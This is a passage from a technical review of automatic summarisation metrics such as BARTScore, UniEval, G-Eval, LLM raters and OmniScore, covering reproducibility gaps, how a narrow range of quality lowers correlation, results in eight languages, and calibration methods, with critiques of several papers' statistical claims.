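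UniEval came closest to its published results, except on fluency. BARTScore matched its published correlation for coherence, but its correlations for consistency and fluency were each about 0.14 lower than published. The choice of BART model does not explain the gap, because even the plain version had published correlations of 0.311 for consistency and 0.248 for fluency. Lu and colleagues had also reproduced BARTScore's figures almost exactly with the official code. The gap therefore probably comes from the procedure, possibly from how the scores were grouped, since Herserant and Guigue do not say whether they computed correlations within each input or pooled the scores across inputs.

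G-Eval's fluency scores were unrelated to the experts' with either model. This is weak evidence about open models in general, because Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, reached 0.402 on fluency when Qian and colleagues had it compare summaries in pairs. G-Eval's released fluency prompt, which uses a scale of 1 to 3, may be part of the problem.

The paper overstates some of G-Eval's changes. It reports that Gemma gained 0.18 on consistency and 0.10 on relevance, but the baselines implied by its reported differences (0.57, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.42) are UniEval's published correlations truncated to two decimals. Measured against G-Eval's own figures, consistency rose by 0.11 and relevance fell by about 0.03.

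ROUGE was also hard to reproduce. Herserant and Guigue compared their results with the BARTScore paper, which does not explain how it combined SummEval's several reference summaries. They found a correlation of 0.06 between ROUGE-2 and fluency, instead of 0.159. Their own metric, SEval-Ex, uses an LLM to check a summary statement by statement. With Qwen, its results were within 0.02 of the published figures, but with Gemma, its correlation with consistency was 0.15 too low.

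The metrics differ more in running time than in their correlation with human judgements. BARTScore took about 30 seconds to score the whole benchmark and UniEval took five minutes. G-Eval took about 60 to 80 minutes per quality with Gemma, and three and a half to just over five hours per quality with Qwen.

### Summaries written by LLMs

SummEval's systems date from 2017 to 2019. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, collected ratings of newer summaries for 48 documents from GUMSum, a dataset that covers 12 genres. Four LLMs each wrote a one-sentence summary of every document, and the dataset supplied five human summaries. Three Master's students in computational linguistics scored all nine on SummEval's four qualities without knowing who or what had written them:

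| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

Casola and colleagues conclude that the LLMs typically scored higher than people. The table supports this for coherence and fluency, where three of the four models scored higher, but only GPT-4o did so on consistency. The students also picked the best of nine summaries of each document. Each LLM won between 11% and 17% of the time and an average human summary won 9%, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

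Casola and colleagues then tested ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings. All of these need a reference text, so the study provides no direct evidence about BARTScore, GPTScore or UniEval. The five metrics' scores correlated weakly with human ratings of individual summaries on SummEval, and generally even more weakly on GUMSum. Adding reference summaries raised the correlations on SummEval but not on GUMSum.

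The ranking of the four LLMs also depended on which reference was used. Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew one reference per document at random, ranked the systems by each metric, and compared the rankings. The average τ between BERTScore's rankings was 0.68 for SummEval's older systems, but only 0.17 for the LLMs on GUMSum. A reference-free metric avoids this source of noise, but it still has to distinguish between four systems that people rate almost equally.

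### Why a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation

Average coherence ranges from 2.28 to 4.18 across SummEval's systems, but only from 4.42 to 4.75 across GUMSum's LLMs. A narrower range lowers a metric's correlation with human ratings even if the metric's errors stay the same, as in the earlier comparison of Newsroom with SummEval. Errors in the human ratings, which the calculation there left out, make the drop steeper.

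Let V be the variance of true quality among the texts, Eₕ the variance of the raters' errors and Eₘ that of the metric's errors, all on the same scale. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the expected Pearson correlation is

r = V / √[(V + Eₕ)(V + Eₘ)]

If both error variances are 0.25, r is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80, for texts of very mixed quality (V = 1), but only 0.1 / 0.35, or 0.29, for texts that are nearly all good (V = 0.1). The reliability ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect metric (Eₘ = 0) would reach, drops from 0.89 to 0.53. Rank correlations also fall, because a small error is enough to swap the ranks of two texts of similar quality.

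So a low correlation on LLM summaries does not prove that a metric has become worse, but it does make the metric less useful for choosing between good systems, which is what most developers now need it for. The formula does not show how much of the fall on GUMSum comes from the narrow range, because GUMSum also differs from SummEval in genre, summary length and raters. Maxime Peyrard reported in 2019 that metrics which agree on poor summaries diverge on better ones, so some of the fall may reflect a real weakness in the metrics.

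*Beyond N-Grams*, a study of summaries in several languages, had this problem in its first round of data collection, when the ratings of summaries written by GPT-3.5 and Gemini clustered too closely. To work around it, the researchers deliberately damaged a third of the summaries by putting nouns and verbs into their dictionary forms, reordering sentences, swapping names and inserting unrelated sentences. This widens the range of ratings and raises the correlation a good metric can reach, but the correlation then partly reflects how well the metric detects planted damage.

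### Longer documents and other subjects

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, compared 14 metrics and several LLM raters on seven sets of human ratings. Three are SummEval and the two QAGS sets, and the other four cover summaries of scientific papers from arXiv, US government reports (GovReport), Reddit posts (TLDR) and patents. The patent ratings are new. Six summarisers each summarised 30 patents on communication and streaming technology, and three graduate students scored the summaries from 1 to 5.

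The study tested BARTScore but not UniEval or GPTScore. It lists two versions, and the one labelled "BARTScore-Gen" is probably the reference-free direction, because it does much better on the QAGS summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles (0.57 against 0.25). The table gives its Kendall's τ with people's ratings, the highest τ of any metric that is not an LLM rater, and the τ for a majority vote of three open LLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

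| Quality and dataset | BARTScore-Gen | Best non-LLM metric | Vote of three LLM raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, SummEval | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Consistency, QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Consistency, QAGS, XSUM | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Consistency, Reddit posts | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Consistency, arXiv | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Consistency, government reports | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
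| Consistency, patents | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Coherence, SummEval | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Coherence, Reddit posts | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fluency, SummEval | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Clarity, patents | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The rows are not comparable because some correlations seem to be calculated across individual summaries and others across systems. The QAGS sets contain one system each, so their figures must come from individual summaries. The Reddit figures must as well, because a τ of 0.05 there is highly significant. The significance levels for the other four datasets are consistent with system-level correlations. The third column is also optimistic, since it reports the best result for each row, chosen after the fact.

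For consistency, BARTScore did well on the two sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries and reasonably well on Reddit posts, but poorly on the very short XSUM summaries. Its correlation for government reports was about zero. The SummaC metric, which shares its name with the collection of labelled summaries mentioned earlier, checks whether the article's sentences support each sentence of the summary. It did better on long documents, with correlations of 0.70 on arXiv and 0.52 on government reports, but poorly on patents, where one version had a τ of 0.40 and the other 0.

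Coherence results are the least reassuring. The best non-LLM metric on SummEval was the Dale–Chall readability formula, which uses only sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. It ignores sentence order, so its τ of 0.53 seems to reflect something other than coherence. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a rater, had a τ of 0.46 with the coherence ratings when prompted about coherence and 0.67 when prompted about fluency. On Reddit posts, no scorer exceeded 0.20. The eight systems there are similarly trained variants, so small differences in quality may have contributed.

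The LLM raters had the most trouble with the long documents. When they judged how much of a government report's important content a summary covers, the vote's τ was 0. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this trouble to length, which they report as about 27,000 words per document. That figure is probably a count of characters, because the same table gives 105 words for the XSUM summaries, which are single sentences, and 343 for SummEval's. The long documents would then have between 4,000 and 5,000 words, which the LLM raters could easily process in full. BART accepts only 1,024 tokens, which may explain BARTScore's poor results on these documents.

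Both collections of long documents are also small, with 12 systems and 17 documents each. With 12 systems, a τ below about 0.45 is not significantly different from zero, so the vote's τ of 0.34 on government reports could be a failure or a moderate success.

### How a τ of 1.0 arises

For patents, the average scores of the three LLM raters had a τ of 1.00 with people's consistency ratings, which the paper describes as near-perfect agreement. This is weak evidence because six systems make only 15 pairs, so swapping the order of one pair would change τ by 0.13. The published consistency values differ by multiples of 0.2, which fits five systems and ten pairs, so one summariser may have been left out of the calculation.

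With five systems, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human one perfectly. Such a match is unlikely in a single test, but more likely when many are run, and Nguyen and colleagues tried more than 20 scorers on several qualities. ROUGE-1's τ of 0.80 is below a perfect 1.00 because it ordered one pair of systems differently from the human ranking. Yet Nguyen and colleagues list the LLM raters' improvement over older metrics on patents as +1.00, because none of the older metrics' correlations was statistically significant and they counted them as zero.

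The patent data still have some value despite the low number of systems, because individual summaries contain errors that any consistency metric should catch. In one, the summariser LongT5 turned "RIBS" (Radio Interface Based Synchronization) into "bribs coordination". A within-input or pooled correlation over the 180 summaries would show whether the metrics detect such errors.

### Eight languages

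*Beyond N-Grams* tested none of the three metrics. It compared ROUGE, BERTScore and other reference-based metrics with human ratings in Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Yoruba. It also tested one LLM rater, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which received the same instructions as the annotators.

Annotators in a pilot hardly agreed on SummEval's four qualities, so the main study used only coherence and completeness, each rated from 1 to 4. Its definition of coherence covers grammar and readability, which makes it closer to SummEval's fluency than to SummEval's coherence. Agreement in the main study, measured by Krippendorff's α, averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness. The lowest value was 0.32, for coherence in Turkish and Arabic, and the highest was 0.71, in Hebrew.

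The languages fall into four groups according to how they build words. Isolating languages such as Chinese and Yoruba mostly use one unit of meaning per word, agglutinative ones such as Turkish and Japanese string units together, and fusional ones blend several into a single form, to a high degree in Arabic and Hebrew. These are some of the Pearson correlations with the coherence ratings:

| Metric | Isolating | Agglutinative | Low fusional | High fusional |
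|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| BERTScore, one model per language | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| COMET | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as rater | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

ROUGE correlates negatively with human ratings of Arabic and Hebrew summaries because it counts different forms of one word as different words. Splitting words into smaller pieces before scoring raises the correlation from −0.25 to 0.10. COMET did best overall, although its developers trained it on ratings of translations and did not design it for summaries.

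The LLM rater did poorly even though a third of the summaries had been deliberately damaged. The rater, Gemini 1.0 Pro, dates from 2023, and current models handle these languages far better, so the figures don't show how well an LLM rater would do now. They do show that G-Eval's results on English news from about the same time did not automatically carry over to other languages. The comparison between language groups is also rough, because the ratings vary in number as well as reliability. Japanese had 188 annotations from a single worker, while Turkish had more than 2,000.

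### Small evaluators in six languages

LLM raters are slow and change with each new version, so Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, built OmniScore, a set of small evaluators that always give the same text the same score. The models have fewer than a billion parameters and were trained on about 564,000 texts in 107 languages, which GPT-4.1 had scored from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. For testing, people rated 8,617 texts in Arabic, Assamese, Bengali, English, Hindi and Nepali, including summaries, translations, headlines, paraphrases and answers to questions. Alam and colleagues compared OmniScore with two Gemini models but not with BARTScore, GPTScore or UniEval.

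Their main measure is the average distance from the human score. The best OmniScore model was off by 0.78 points, Gemini 3 Flash by 0.92 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 1.01, and the researchers conclude that small models are the more reliable scorers. But the human ratings average 4.33, so a program that gave every text a 5 would be off by only 0.67 and would beat them all. The same calculation for each task gives:

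| Task | Best model | A 5 for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Answers to questions | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Translations | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Paraphrases, which people rated lowest, were the only texts on which any model did better than the constant. The results tables contain no correlations, so it is unknown whether OmniScore ranks texts correctly. The published agreement between annotators, 0.84, has a similar weakness because it compares their disagreement with the largest disagreement possible on the scale. It therefore stays high when everyone gives 4s and 5s, whereas Krippendorff's α would fall.

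One likely cause of the errors is that GPT-4.1 scored summaries much lower than people did. It gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24, though both sets came from the same dataset of BBC news. A model that learned GPT-4.1's standard will mark such summaries far too low, even if it ranks them well.

### Calibration

Correlation, as noted earlier, ignores the level of a metric's scores, and *calibration* concerns exactly that. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, define a metric as calibrated if, for every score p,

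E[T | Y = p] = p

Y is the metric's score, T is the target (such as a human rating on the same scale), and E means the average. Summaries that score 0.85 should have an average target of 0.85.

Calibration and correlation can come apart completely. Here are four invented summaries:

| Summary | People | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
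| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Metric A has a correlation of 1 but is badly calibrated, so a developer who published every summary it scored above 0.55 would publish all four. Metric B is perfectly calibrated, since the summaries it scores 0.5 average 0.5, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Choosing the best of several drafts requires correlation, and a fixed pass mark also requires calibration. In DeLucia and Dredze's test, UniEval gave human-written scientific text much lower coherence scores than human-written news, so a pass mark chosen on news would reject most of the scientific text.

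Liu and colleagues correct the level separately for different kinds of text:

1. A language model turns each article and its summary into an embedding, and a simple linear model predicts a raw score from it.
2. A clustering program groups similar pairs, so that news and medical texts, for example, can end up in different groups.
3. Within each group, the program sorts a set of examples by raw score and fits a curve to their target scores that never goes down. If the targets are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 in that order, it replaces the last two with their average, 0.7.
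4. A new summary's raw score is converted with the curve for its group.

Because the curve never goes down, the correction can tie two summaries in the same group but cannot reverse their order. The correction can make a pass mark meaningful, but it won't turn a poor ranking within a group into a good one.

The main experiment used scores from other automatic metrics as targets rather than human ratings. Liu and colleagues say the consistency, fluency and coherence scores came from UniEval, but they cite the paper that introduced the UniSumEval benchmark, so the source of those scores is unclear. They did not test BARTScore, GPTScore or UniEval against human judgements.

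Liu and colleagues' one test with human ratings compared a version of G-Eval with human faithfulness scores from UniSumEval. Their correction lowered the average calibration error from 0.017 to 0.007. This error is the average gap between a score and the mean human rating of the texts that receive it. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the metric's score and the human rating of each summary, rose from 0.052 to 0.060. Liu and colleagues report an improvement on both measures, but a higher Brier score is worse. An older correction method lowered both errors, to 0.010 and 0.047. Both methods need human-rated texts of the same kind as those a developer wants to score.
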